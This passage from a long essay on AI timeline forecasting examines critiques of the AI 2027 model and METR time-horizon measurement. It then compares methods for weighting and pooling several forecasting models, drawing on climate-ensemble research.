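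Lifland had already started sampling the 10% figure in a revised version, and he admitted that he had spent little time on alternatives to the original curve. He later estimated the acceleration from his own experience of coding, without looking at what his answers implied for the model. Comparing the step from one to four hours with that from one to four weeks implied that each doubling is about 7% shorter than the last, while comparing one to four weeks with one to four years implied 30%. If those intuitions are right, a constant 10% is too fast at first and too slow later. He kept the rate constant for simplicity, with a new median of 8%.

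Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that the recent speed-up in METR's data is weak evidence for acceleration, so the case for it rests mainly on two arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and a finite horizon can only become infinite with a finite amount of effective compute if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. The second is that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over between projects, whereas short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge.

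titotal doubts both. An AI that could do thousand-year tasks would be extremely powerful without having an infinite horizon, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones for AI to learn from. Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If the horizon measures only how long the same task takes people, an AI can succeed at every task people can do. If it measures the difficulty of the task itself, there will always be something too hard. But even with Lifland's definition, the argument from infinite horizons establishes only that growth must accelerate eventually. He accepts that it could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end, and in that case the accelerating curve would give dates that are much too early.

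titotal's next objection was that every run started at exactly 15 minutes, even though METR's estimate had a wide error bar. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it plausible to add this uncertainty but expected little effect. The example model supports them. Halving today's horizon on its accelerating curve delays the milestone by a month and a half if the first doubling still takes four months, and by less than four and a half months if we lengthen the first doubling as they recommend.

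The hindcast, which compares a model's output for a past period with what happened, was more damaging. When titotal ran the *AI 2027* model backwards, its accelerating curve missed the earlier horizons badly. The model's factor for how much AI speeds up AI research was also about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean AI was slowing researchers down.

The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated the factor, which rises from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. The code interpolated the whole factor on a logarithmic scale, which gives 3.06 at the halfway point and drops below 1 when extended into the past. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the amount above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives a factor of 1.87 at the halfway point and never falls below 1. After the correction, the accelerating curve fitted the past much better and the constant one fitted it worse. Lifland and Kokotajlo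 called the good fit luck because they had not run a hindcast before publishing.

That correction alone moved the median date nine months later. Together with other fixes, many prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, it moved Lifland's median in this version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

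The project's later model still has a parameter for acceleration, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". It is the effective compute needed for one doubling of the time horizon divided by the effective compute needed for the previous doubling. Growth accelerates when the factor is below 1. Kwa reports in a note for METR that changing this factor alone can move the forecast arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, and this shift isn't caused by a bug. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to pin the factor down.

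### How much measurement error matters

Critics of time horizons often focus on how METR calculates them. In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much that matters by replacing the logistic curve that relates an AI's success rate to task length. The alternatives included curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, a single slope shared by all AI models, and methods that assume no particular curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. If horizons double every four months, these differences correspond to about 2.3 and 4 months of progress.

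The logistic curve gives very short tasks a success rate of almost 100%, so a few careless failures on them flatten the whole curve and push up the 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. A version of the curve with a shared slope best predicted results on unseen groups of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critique that fits new models to METR's data, uses that version as its baseline.

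Errors in the human times may also matter. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. To estimate the effect of this noise, it added more noise to the data, measured how the horizon changed and extrapolated back to zero noise. On average, this correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, but METR considers the result very uncertain. Using only the private tasks lowers the horizon by 40%, or about three months of growth.

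The sample of tasks is a larger problem. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months at the example model's pace. That is longer than the gap between the example model's accelerating and constant curves, but shorter than the gap between its constant and slowing curves. As in METR's 2025 resampling, however, this error affects a trend through many AI models less than it affects a single horizon.

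The LessWrong reanalysis contains a larger disagreement about the length of the horizon. Its 80% horizons are roughly ten times as long for tasks of average difficulty for their length as for randomly chosen tasks, because unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate. Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the version for random tasks, and the author withdrew the claim that METR had calculated the version for average tasks. The estimates still differ: for what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's is 42 minutes, while the reanalysis has about 110 minutes for average tasks and 5 for random ones.

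The shape of the curve changes the dates more than this tenfold gap does. In the reanalysis, an 80% horizon of 125 years arrives later with a constant doubling time than with the quadratic curve, by 34 months for average tasks and 44 months for random ones. Switching from average to random tasks delays it by 20 months with a constant doubling time and by 10 months with the quadratic curve.

Measurement error does make it harder to tell which curve AI is following. A METR employee, commenting on *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that many different success-rate curves still produce an exponential trend in horizons. But errors that affect only the newest models can bend the end of the trend, and Opus 4.6 was far more sensitive to METR's choices than older models because it was closest to the limit of the tasks. The table shows how slowly the example model's curves separate after May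 2026:

| Shape of growth | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 31 hours | 153 hours | 1,245 hours |
| Constant doubling time | 24 hours | 68 hours | 192 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 20 hours | 45 hours | 92 hours |

After a year, the highest value is about 1.5 times the lowest, which is less than the twofold difference between METR's fitting methods for the 80% horizon. After two years, the three curves are distinguishable with any reasonable fitting method, but by then the accelerating curve is about a month from the milestone. All nine values are also above METR's 16-hour limit for reliable results.

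### What a hindcast can rule out

A hindcast is good at exposing coding errors and parameter values that contradict what the modeller believes about the past. A single plot of earlier years showed that something was wrong with the *AI 2027* model, which had a bug its authors hadn't noticed. But people look for bugs when the fit is bad, so an error that happens to improve the fit can stay in the code for much longer.

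The record can also rule out a curve that misses past results by more than the measurement error, if the forecaster thinks the curve applied at the time. Someone who believes that training for reasoning changed the pace in 2024 will expect a four-month doubling time to fit 2020 badly. Lifland and Kokotajlo make this point to defend their constant curve. They also give little weight to models before GPT-3.5, because METR measured those with a different kind of task. Both reasons are fair, but a forecaster could excuse almost any bad fit this way, so it is safer to write down which years the curve should cover before plotting it.

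A good fit is weaker evidence for a curve when the modeller has already seen the data. titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and they fit almost equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other reaches a few months. Data that arrive after publication are a better test, as the S-curve with its ceiling of about four and a half hours shows.

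A hindcast cannot test a mechanism that had barely begun to operate in the period it covers, which is why Kwa doubts that he can test his own model on past data. It also cannot test the required horizon or detect a ceiling far above today's level. After discarding every curve that fails, a forecaster will still have one that reaches the example milestone in 2028, one that reaches it in 2029 and one that never does, and cannot determine from the record alone how much probability to give each.

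## Weighting several models and combining them into one distribution

Suppose a forecaster has kept four curves: one that accelerates, one that is constant, one that slows and one that never reaches the milestone. To publish a single distribution, they have to decide how much weight to give each model and which formula to use to combine the weighted curves.

### Equal weights and weights by judgement

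We can use the example model's four curves as the members. Three of them reach the milestone, at 25, 37.5 and 58 months after May 2026. The fourth has a ceiling below the milestone and never reaches it. To allow for uncertain parameters, we can give each of the first three a lognormal distribution of arrival times, with the curve's own arrival time as the median and an 80% range from the median divided by 1.8 to the median multiplied by 1.8. This is about as wide as the range we got earlier by sampling the parameters.

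Even equal weights depend on how the forecaster lists the models. With 25% on each of the four members, the milestone has a 35% chance of arriving within three years. If the forecaster splits the accelerating member into a quadratic curve and a power law that give the same dates, each of the five members gets 20%, and the chance rises to 44% without any new evidence.

A forecaster who sets weights by judgement can avoid this by first estimating the probability of each broad assumption and then dividing it among that assumption's versions. The worked example below uses 30% for acceleration, 40% for a constant doubling time, 20% for slowing growth and 10% for never. These weights, like the model's other inputs, are illustrative.

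### Bayesian model averaging

Bayesian model averaging starts from prior weights and adjusts them according to how well each model predicted the data. If p_k is the prior weight of model k and L_k is the probability that this model gave to the data, the new weight is:

w_k = p_k × L_k / (p_1 × L_1 + … + p_K × L_K)

If the record were 100 times as probable under the accelerating curve as under each of the others, the weight on acceleration would rise from 30% to 98%. If it were only 1.5 times as probable, the weight would rise to 39%. When the models fit almost equally well, the L terms nearly cancel and the weights stay close to their prior values.

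The constant curve and the one that levels off at 1,000 hours are in this situation, since they still predict 96 and 88 hours after 20 months. Suppose METR then measured exactly 96 hours, with a typical error of a factor of 1.5. The odds between the two curves would move only from 4:1 to about 4.1:1, so the 10% probability of "never" would still come almost entirely from the forecaster's own judgement.

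The method also assumes that one of the candidate models is true. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking and Posterior Predictive* (2024) notes that standard software makes this assumption and usually gives every model the same prior weight by default. But nobody believes that each doubling of the horizon takes exactly 10% less time than the last. If every candidate is false, more data eventually push all the weight onto the one closest to the truth (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017, *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*), which leaves the forecaster nearly certain of a model they know is wrong.

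Another difficulty is that L_k averages a model's fit over all the parameter values the forecaster considered possible, rather than taking the fit at the best ones. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 hardly changes the fitted model's predictions, but it divides the model's posterior probability by about ten. A forecaster who cautiously chose wide parameter ranges for one curve and narrow ranges for another would therefore lower the first curve's weight.

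A common shortcut replaces L_k with e raised to the model's leave-one-out score. The scores of the four curves fitted to METR's data differ by up to about 6 points, so with equal prior weights the best curve would get about 400 times (e⁶) the weight of the worst, based on a score that hardly tests the trend. Yao and colleagues recommend allowing for the uncertainty in these scores, which moves the weights away from 0 and 1.

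### Stacking

Stacking does not ask which model is true. It looks for the mixture of models that best predicts data the models have not seen. The forecaster leaves out one observation at a time, as in the comparison of the four curves. If p_k(y_i) is the probability that model k gives to the left-out observation y_i, they choose weights that are not negative, add up to 1 and maximise the average of:

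ln(w_1 × p_1(y_i) + … + w_K × p_K(y_i))

Yao and colleagues compared stacking with Bayesian averaging on data from a bell curve centred at 3.4. The eight candidate models were bell curves of the same width, centred at each whole number from 1 to 8. As the sample grew, Bayesian averaging put all its weight on the curve centred at 3, while stacking kept a mixture and predicted new data better in all but the smallest samples. They then added more copies of the curve centred at 4. The extra copies made Bayesian averaging put more weight on that curve and predict worse, but had no effect on the stacked prediction beyond numerical noise. This insensitivity to copies would help with timeline models, because some of them are near copies, such as the example model and the simple uplift formula.

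Stacking needs a lot of data. Yao and colleagues found it unstable in very small samples, and their estimates of predictive accuracy were poor with fewer than five observations per parameter. By that standard, the 33-parameter version of the AI Futures Model would need at least 165 observations.

Another problem is that stacking weights the candidate curves by how well they predict past horizons, while a timeline forecaster wants to know arrival dates. The curves predict past horizons almost equally well but disagree about arrival dates. Korenblit's 64% weight for a trend with one break came from a calculation of this kind, so it is not a 64% probability that the curve is true.

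For now, forecasters have to set the weights in a timeline ensemble mostly by judgement. They can use the data to remove curves that fit badly, then update the weights on the remaining curves as their predictions diverge.

### Pooling the probabilities

The linear pool is a weighted average of the members' probabilities for each date. If F_k(t) is the probability of arrival by date t according to model k, the pooled probability is:

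F(t) = w_1 × F_1(t) + … + w_K × F_K(t)

This follows from the ordinary rules of probability if exactly one member's assumptions hold and the weights are the chances of each. For the example:

| Member | Weight | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating | 30% | 79% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| Constant | 40% | 46% | 85% | 99% |
| Slowing | 20% | 15% | 53% | 94% |
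| Never | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear pool | | 45% | 74% | 89% |

The pool and the constant curve assign almost the same probability to the first three years. The median moves only from 37.5 months to 39, because the accelerating member offsets most of the delay from the slowing one and "never". A forecaster who looked only at the median could conclude that the shape of growth hardly matters.

The pool's late tail is very different from that of constant growth alone. With constant growth alone, the 90th percentile comes after 67.5 months, or 5.6 years. The pool has no 90th percentile, because 10% of its weight is on "never" and its curve approaches 90% without reaching it. After ten years, the pool still gives an 11.4% probability that the milestone has not been reached. If the forecaster moved half of the weight on "never" to the constant curve, the 90th percentile would be 7.4 years.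 The late end of the published range therefore depends on whether the forecaster gives "never" 5% or 10%, and there are no data for choosing between them.

### Averaging the dates

Forecasters can also average the members' dates instead of their probabilities. For each percentile q, they take the date t_k(q) at which each model reaches it and calculate:

t(q) = w_1 × t_1(q) + … + w_K × t_K(q)

With equal weights on the accelerating and constant curves, the combined median would be halfway between their medians of 25 and 37.5 months. The method tends to preserve the models' typical width. If the models all have the same shape and width but different centres, the combined distribution has that same width, just as it would if the models agreed.

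Averaging percentiles fails if any model gives some probability to the milestone never arriving. If a model with 10% of the weight rules the milestone out entirely, all its percentiles are infinite, and so are the weighted averages. The combined forecast then gives the milestone no chance of arriving, even though 90% of the weight is on models in which it does. The problem is less obvious when a model's cumulative probability levels off at 80%. Its percentiles above the 80th are infinite, so the combined curve also levels off at 80%, even if that model has only 1% of the weight.

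Survey researchers also have to decide how to handle answers of "never". For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to do various shares of human tasks, and treated any answer above 5,000 years as "never". Of the 164 people who completed the survey, 15 gave such an answer for AI that can do 99% of tasks. The researchers appear to have discarded these answers because they could not analyse them numerically, so the resulting curves leave out 9% of respondents. An equally weighted linear pool could have included them as a 9% probability that the milestone never arrives. The researchers' own method, which took the median of the experts' curves, could also have included them, as curves that stay at zero.

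A forecaster who wants to average dates should therefore deal with "never" separately. They can pool the probability that the milestone ever arrives, which is 90% here, and average the dates of only the members that reach it.

### Averaging the log odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives:

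ln(F / (1 − F)) = w_1 × ln(F_1 / (1 − F_1)) + … + w_K × ln(F_K / (1 − F_K))

This is the same as taking a weighted geometric mean of the odds. Extreme probabilities have more influence than in a linear pool, since going from 1% to 0.1% changes the log odds as much as going from 50% to about 9%. At exactly 0%, the log odds are minus infinity, so one member at 0% makes the combined probability 0%, regardless of the others.

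Replacing the zero with a small number does not really help, because the result depends on which number is used, and few forecasters could explain why they chose one over another. If the "never" member gets a 0.1% chance of arrival by any date, averaging the log odds gives a 33% chance within three years. If it gets a one-in-a-million chance, the result is 20%.

The three methods can be compared fairly by leaving out "never" and keeping the other weights in the same proportions:

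| Method | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Not arrived after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 17.8 months | 35.9 months | 74.0 months | 1.5% |
| Averaging dates | 21.0 months | 37.9 months | 68.2 months | 0.6% |
| Averaging log odds | 20.6 months | 36.1 months | 63.3 months | 0.4% |

The medians differ by at most two months. But the linear pool puts about four times as much probability beyond ten years as averaging log odds does, because it shrinks the tail of a model with long timelines only in proportion to that model's weight.

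### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

A linear pool is too wide if each of its members is already calibrated. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) shows that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is always miscalibrated and less decisive than it should be.

Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each have an independent clue that is right 80% of the time. Each forecasts either 80% or 20%, and both are calibrated. When both forecast 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, because two independent clues are rarely both wrong. The linear pool still gives 80%, because it averages the two forecasts without accounting for the different evidence behind them.

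Averaging the log odds also gives 80% in this case. Adding them, with a weight of 1 on each forecaster, gives the correct 94%. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes a general family of formulas that includes log-odds averaging, and some of these formulas allow weights that sum to more than one. But adding the log odds is right only when the clues are independent. Timeline forecasters mostly read the same METR results, so adding their log odds would count that evidence several times.

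Gneiting and Ranjan extend the result to whole distributions. Forecasts can be checked by recording the percentile at which each past outcome fell. As in the climate scientists' rank histograms, a cluster in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide. An outcome that falls at the 90th percentile of one forecast and the 40th of another falls at the 65th percentile of an equally weighted pool. This averaging pulls the percentiles towards the middle.

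The variance of a linear pool is the average variance of its members plus a term for the disagreement between their means. According to Knüppel and Krüger, this second term makes the pool's variance too large if the members' own variances are already right. They suggest removing it, and found that doing so improved results in simulations and in inflation forecasts.

Another remedy is to adjust the pooled probability with a curve. Ranjan and Gneiting's beta-transformed pool uses the cumulative beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. The curve changes nothing when both are 1, but when both are 2 it turns 80% into 90% and 20% into 10%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to forecasts of when an event will happen, which is the form a timeline forecaster needs. The paper estimates the parameters from past cases,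 and *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes how to do this by maximum likelihood.

Timeline forecasters have no such past cases. If they set α and β to 2 anyway, the example's ceiling would rise from 90% to 97%, and the probability of never reaching the milestone would fall from 10% to 3%, without evidence to support the change.

There are also two reasons to doubt that these corrections suit timeline models. First, the models are probably too narrow already, as some of the single-model climate ensembles were. Gneiting and Ranjan point out that linear pooling often works well in practice because it widens forecasts that are too narrow. Second, the theorem is about forecasters who each hold part of the evidence, but the accelerating and constant curves in the example are rival hypotheses about the same evidence. One forecaster can give them 30% and 40% without treating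 either as a calibrated forecast. Disagreement among the three members that predict arrival accounts for about 31% of their combined variance in the logarithm of the arrival time. Removing it would remove the structural uncertainty that the forecaster built the ensemble to represent.

A linear pool is therefore the better way to combine rival models. Averaging log odds makes more sense for combining forecasts from several people who have each considered all the models, provided nobody gives a probability of 0% or 100%.

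### How published forecasts set their weights

In her 2020 biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra weighted several estimates of the computation required to train transformative AI, which she called anchors, by her own judgement of how plausible each was. She gave 5% to the computation in a human lifetime and reserved 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were far too low. She then combined the resulting distribution with projections of spending, chip prices and software efficiency to get a distribution over dates, with a median in the early 2050s.

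The weights mattered less than one might expect. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that keeping only the middle anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. The middle anchor assumes a system like the human brain that has to plan over hours or days. The pooled example's median barely moves for much the same reason. As in that example, the outer anchors can still affect the tails.

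The larger error was in the projections of effective compute, which all the anchors shared, so no choice of weights could have corrected it. Cotra projected growth of about 3.6-fold a year, but growth estimated from later data was 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from software, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the roughly 30% she expected. Alexander describes the gap between the AI of 2020 and the required level as about twelve factors of ten. At constant rates, closing that gap takes 22 years with Cotra's growth and under 12 with the actual growth.

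*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating the required computation was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander's check does not answer this objection. If removing most of the anchors hardly changes the result, the result does not depend much on their weights, but the middle anchor could still be wrong.

*AI 2027* weighted curve shapes instead. Its forecasters each gave roughly 40% to 45% to a constant doubling time and about the same to accelerating growth, leaving 10% to 20% for other shapes. Their case for acceleration also included the claim that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal pointed out that a shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

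None of these arguments implies a particular percentage, and the choice has a large effect. Giving 45% each to the accelerating and constant curves in the example and 10% to the slowing one would raise the chance of arrival within three years from 45% to 58%. The chance within ten years would be 99%, since "never" would have no weight.

Epoch AI had eight staff members weight five models according to how likely each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate, and then averaged their answers:

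| Model | Average weight | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors (base rates for research programmes) | 28% | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions (how often the economy has shifted to a new mode of growth) | 16% | 8% | 21% |
| Insights-based (steady accumulation of discoveries) | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation (simulating a human brain) | 3% | 25% | 88% |

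The staff agreed that the first two models deserved most of the weight but disagreed on how to divide it. Individual weights for the biological anchors report ranged from 14% to 83%. Most people preferred models built on the inputs to AI research, but gave brain emulation little weight because it has so little to do with current AI.

Epoch AI combined the models with a linear pool because they start from different assumptions, and the weights stand in for the probability that each set of assumptions is right. This gave a 27% chance by 2050, a 54% chance by 2100 and a median of 2089. For five forecasts based on people's overall judgement, Epoch AI averaged the log odds instead, because these people had already taken many considerations into account. The staff weighted each forecast by how well calibrated they thought its source was, with 40% for Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with strong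 records. The resulting median was 2045.

To fill in the years between the published figures, Epoch AI fitted a smooth curve called a gamma distribution to each forecast. The cumulative probability under such a curve always approaches 100%, so any chance of "never" is turned into a chance of arrival in the distant future. The 90th percentile of the pooled models is the year 3022, a date that depends more on the fitted curves than on evidence about AI.

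Epoch AI warns that the combined timeline is sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling method. For example, the insights-based model's median lies beyond the year 3000, so if one averages the models' medians, giving it a weight of even 3% would make the result at least 28 years later than if it had agreed with the biological anchors report. For the probability of arrival by 2050, however, the weights matter more than the pooling method. Applying the average weights to the figures in the table gives 29% with a linear pool and 24% with log odds, while a linear pool with each staff member's own weights gives 16% to 41%.

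## Checking whether the ensemble mean beats its members

Pooling several models keeps their disagreement visible in the published range, but it may not make the forecast more accurate. Climate scientists have studied this because the average of many climate models often matches observations better than almost any single model. Rougier notes in *Ensemble averaging and mean squared error* that in the IPCC's 2013 comparison of 42 models, the ensemble mean beat more than half of them on every variable and often beat them all. Some of this success follows from algebra and would occur with any set of models, but the rest depends on conditions that a forecast of a single date does not meet.

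### What the algebra guarantees

Suppose n models predict m_1 to m_n for a quantity whose true value is y, and let M be the mean of their predictions. Each model's error, m_i − y, is the sum of m_i − M and M − y. If we square this sum and average over the models, the cross term disappears, because the deviations from the mean add up to zero. Rearranging the rest gives:

(M − y)² = average of (m_i − y)² − average of (m_i − M)²

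The squared error of the ensemble mean equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of the members. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) traces this identity to papers from as early as 1969. Since a variance cannot be negative, the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average. The identity does not show whether the mean beats the best member.

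The example model's accelerating, constant and slowing curves reach the milestone after 25, 37.5 and 58 months. Their mean is 40.2 months and their variance is 185.

| Milestone arrives after | Squared error of the mean | Average squared error of the members | Squared error of the best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | 407 | 592 | 25 (accelerating) |
| 37.5 months | 7 | 192 | 0 (constant) |
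| 45 months | 23 | 208 | 56 (constant) |
| 100 months | 3,580 | 3,765 | 1,764 (slowing) |

The ensemble mean beats the average member by 185 in every row, because the gain depends only on how far apart the members' forecasts are. The mean beats all three members only if the milestone arrives between about 39 and 49 months after May 2026.

Rougier proves a similar inequality for every convex penalty, including absolute error in months. In the last row, where the milestone arrives after 100 months, the ensemble mean is 59.8 months too early and its members are also 59.8 months too early on average, so averaging gains nothing on that measure. The mean has an advantage of 185 in squared error only because squaring penalises the accelerating curve's 75-month miss so heavily. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, warns that when climate scientists find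 the mean more accurate than the average model, the result may follow from algebra rather than be an empirical finding.

A large gain over the average member can even be the result of adding a bad model. Suppose we add a fourth model that predicts 150 months, and the milestone arrives after 37.5 months. The squared error of the mean rises from 7 to 908, but the members' average squared error rises from 192 to 3,308, so the mean's lead grows from 185 to about 2,400. A commenter on julesandjames' *that multi model mean result again* (2010), a post on the blog of Annan and Hargreaves, points out that a bad model can make the mean worse than before while the mean still beats the average member of the new ensemble. A useful test therefore compares the mean with the best members, or with the forecast people would have used otherwise.

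### Errors that the members share

If the models' errors were independent and averaged zero, adding more models would keep improving the mean. Let s² be the variance of each model's error and r the correlation between any two errors. The sum of n errors has a variance of n × s² plus n(n − 1) × r × s², and dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean's error:

s² × (r + (1 − r) / n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first does not. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the mean as a percentage of one model's:

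| Correlation r | 2 models | 3 models | 10 models | 100 models | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 58% | 32% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 82% | 74% | 71% | 71% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 97% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging any number of models does no better than averaging two independent ones, and ten models already achieve most of the possible gain. At a correlation of 0.9, adding a second model hardly helps.

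Each model's error has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. If both parts have a standard deviation of 10 months, half the variance is shared, so the correlation r between two models' errors is 0.5. Averaging many models cancels out their own parts, but the shared part still has a standard deviation of 10 months however many models the forecaster adds.

A simple average of climate models can mislead, according to *Machine learning for weather and climate are worlds apart* (Watson-Parris, 2020), because many of the models share components and so are not truly independent, and some are demonstrably better or worse in certain respects. Annan and Hargreaves reproduce a 2010 analysis by Knutti and colleagues in which the error of the mean levels off, as models are added, at more than half the error of a single model. In the same analysis, averaging a few good models worked better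 than averaging a larger group that included poorer ones.

*Model Averaging from a Geometrical Perspective* (Winter and Nychka, 2008) shows that the best model beats every weighted average if, for every pair of models, the product of their errors, averaged over all observations, is larger than the best model's mean squared error. In the example, an arrival after 100 months leaves errors of −75, −62.5 and −42 months. The smallest product is 2,625, which exceeds the slowing curve's squared error of 1,764, so no choice of weights could have matched that curve.

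For a single date, the ensemble mean can't beat its best member when all the members are too early or all are too late. A shared error, such as the one in the compute projections behind all of Cotra's biological anchors, makes it more likely that they all miss in the same direction.

Winter and Nychka also suggest that, when all the available models are about equally bad, forecasters should choose those whose errors are as opposed as possible. Timeline forecasters cannot measure the correlation between errors in arrival dates, since no arrival has happened, but they can judge which models are likely to err in opposite directions. A model that allows for a chip shortage would probably add more to an ensemble of accelerating curves than another accelerating curve would, even if it looked somewhat less plausible.

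### Why the mean does so well in climate science

The algebra explains why the ensemble mean beats the average climate model, but not why it often beats nearly every individual model. Annan and Hargreaves cite a 2008 evaluation by Gleckler and colleagues in which the ensemble mean and median scored best in most cases. Christiansen (2018), in *Ensemble averaging and the curse of dimensionality*, adds that the mean's error is often 30% smaller than the median error of the individual models, and uses geometry to explain both results.

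A climate model's output is a map with thousands of values, which we can treat as one point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Points drawn independently from one distribution in such a space nearly all lie at about the same distance from the centre, and in directions at right angles to one another. If that distance is σ, two points are √2 × σ apart, by Pythagoras's theorem. If the real climate behaves like one more draw from the same distribution, each model is √2 × σ from reality. The mean of the models is at the centre, only σ from reality, so its error is 29% smaller than a single model's.

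Christiansen (2021), in *The blessing of dimensionality for the analysis of climate data*, checked the geometry on 45 models' maps of monthly temperature. On average, two models differed by 3.66 °C and a model differed from the mean by 2.57 °C, a ratio of 1.42, very close to √2. The same reasoning implies a correlation of 0.5 between two models' errors, because both errors include the distance from the centre to the same real climate. Many studies have found correlations of about 0.5, at which the earlier formula puts the mean's error at 71% of a single model's.

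The number of dimensions matters because it limits luck. With thousands of values to match, no model can be right by chance on most of them. With a single value, many can. Assume a large ensemble in which the models and the truth all come from the same bell curve, with equal spread in every dimension. We can then calculate how many models should lie closer to the truth than the mean does:

| Independent dimensions | Share of models that beat the mean |
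|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 5 | 16% |
| 10 | 7% |
| 25 | 1% |

Christiansen estimates that typical climate data have only about 25 to 100 independent dimensions, because neighbouring places have similar climates. Annan and Hargreaves got 4.6 for temperature, 7.5 for rainfall and 3.4 for air pressure across an older set of models, and julesandjames' *because the stakes are so low* (2018) calls Christiansen's claim of high dimensionality plainly wrong. The post also objects that his explanation requires reality to come from exactly the same distribution as the models, although the mean does well even when it doesn't.

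The two sides are describing somewhat different data, but their dispute does not need settling here because an arrival date has one dimension on either account. Even if a timeline ensemble met the theory's requirement that reality behave like another member, about a third of its members would be closer to the truth than the mean, and the forecaster could not know in advance which ones.

Rougier's explanation does not require the models' biases to cancel. Suppose a model's error at each point on the map is the sum of a constant bias and a random part with standard deviation σ. Over a large map, the model's mean squared error is roughly its squared bias plus σ². For the mean of n models, it is roughly the square of their average bias plus σ² / n. Averaging removes most of the random part. With enough models, the mean can therefore beat every member even if most of the biases point the same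 way, as long as each bias is smaller in size than σ.

He tested this in simulations with 42 models and only 22 points on the map. When he drew the biases from between −σ/2 and σ, the mean had at least a 94% chance of beating every model in each of 30 trial sets. When he raised every bias by σ, the mean still beat more than half the models but no longer came first. With those raised biases on a very large map, about six of the 42 models would typically have beaten it. The explanation also relies on having many points, so that a model's good luck at some is offset by bad luck at others. A milestone arrives only once, so a model that gets its date right by luck has no other points at which to lose its lead.

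### An experiment with hundreds of models

Researchers cannot build hundreds of full climate models to see how the mean changes, so *Understanding the superiority of multi-model ensemble forecasts through reservoir computing* (Estevez Moya, Martinuzzi and colleagues, 2026) uses small neural networks called reservoir computers. The connections inside each network are random and fixed, and training sets only the weights that turn the network's internal state into a prediction. Networks with different random connections become different models, even when trained on the same data.

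The researchers trained 100 of these models on the Hénon map, a simple equation with chaotic behaviour, and made each one forecast many steps ahead by feeding its predictions back into itself. The models' errors differed by a factor of almost 100, but their mean forecast had an error nearly as low as the best model's. Weighting the models according to their accuracy in earlier tests reduced the error further.

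When the researchers plotted the forecasts, they could see why the errors cancelled. A chaotic system stretches small differences in some directions and shrinks them in others. After several steps, the forecasts formed a line along the stretching direction, with the truth somewhere in the middle. The models erred in opposite directions along this line, so their average landed close to the truth.

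The researchers then compared ensembles of 10 to 320 models, with 250 ensembles of each size. If the errors had been independent and well behaved, each doubling of ensemble size would have cut the error of the mean by 29%. The actual reduction was smaller, which the researchers attribute to the occasional very bad model.

The models in this experiment shared their training data, as timeline models do, but the data were nearly exact and came from the same system that the models had to predict. The experiment shows that averaging can remove errors that come from differences between models, but it does not test how averaging performs when the shared data contain an error, such as inflated time horizons.

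### The hot model problem

A plain average depends on which models are in it. Climate centres choose whether to join the standard comparison projects, a practice that Manski, borrowing Knutti's phrase, calls "model democracy". Nobody screens out the weaker models, because the field has no agreed criteria for doing so.

This became a practical problem with CMIP6, the sixth round of these comparisons. Several of its models have a climate sensitivity above 5 °C, the top of the range that the IPCC judged very likely in its 2021 report (2 to 5 °C). These "hot" models raise the raw mean, so for its main projections of global temperature the IPCC instead combined the models with other evidence, including the warming that had already occurred.

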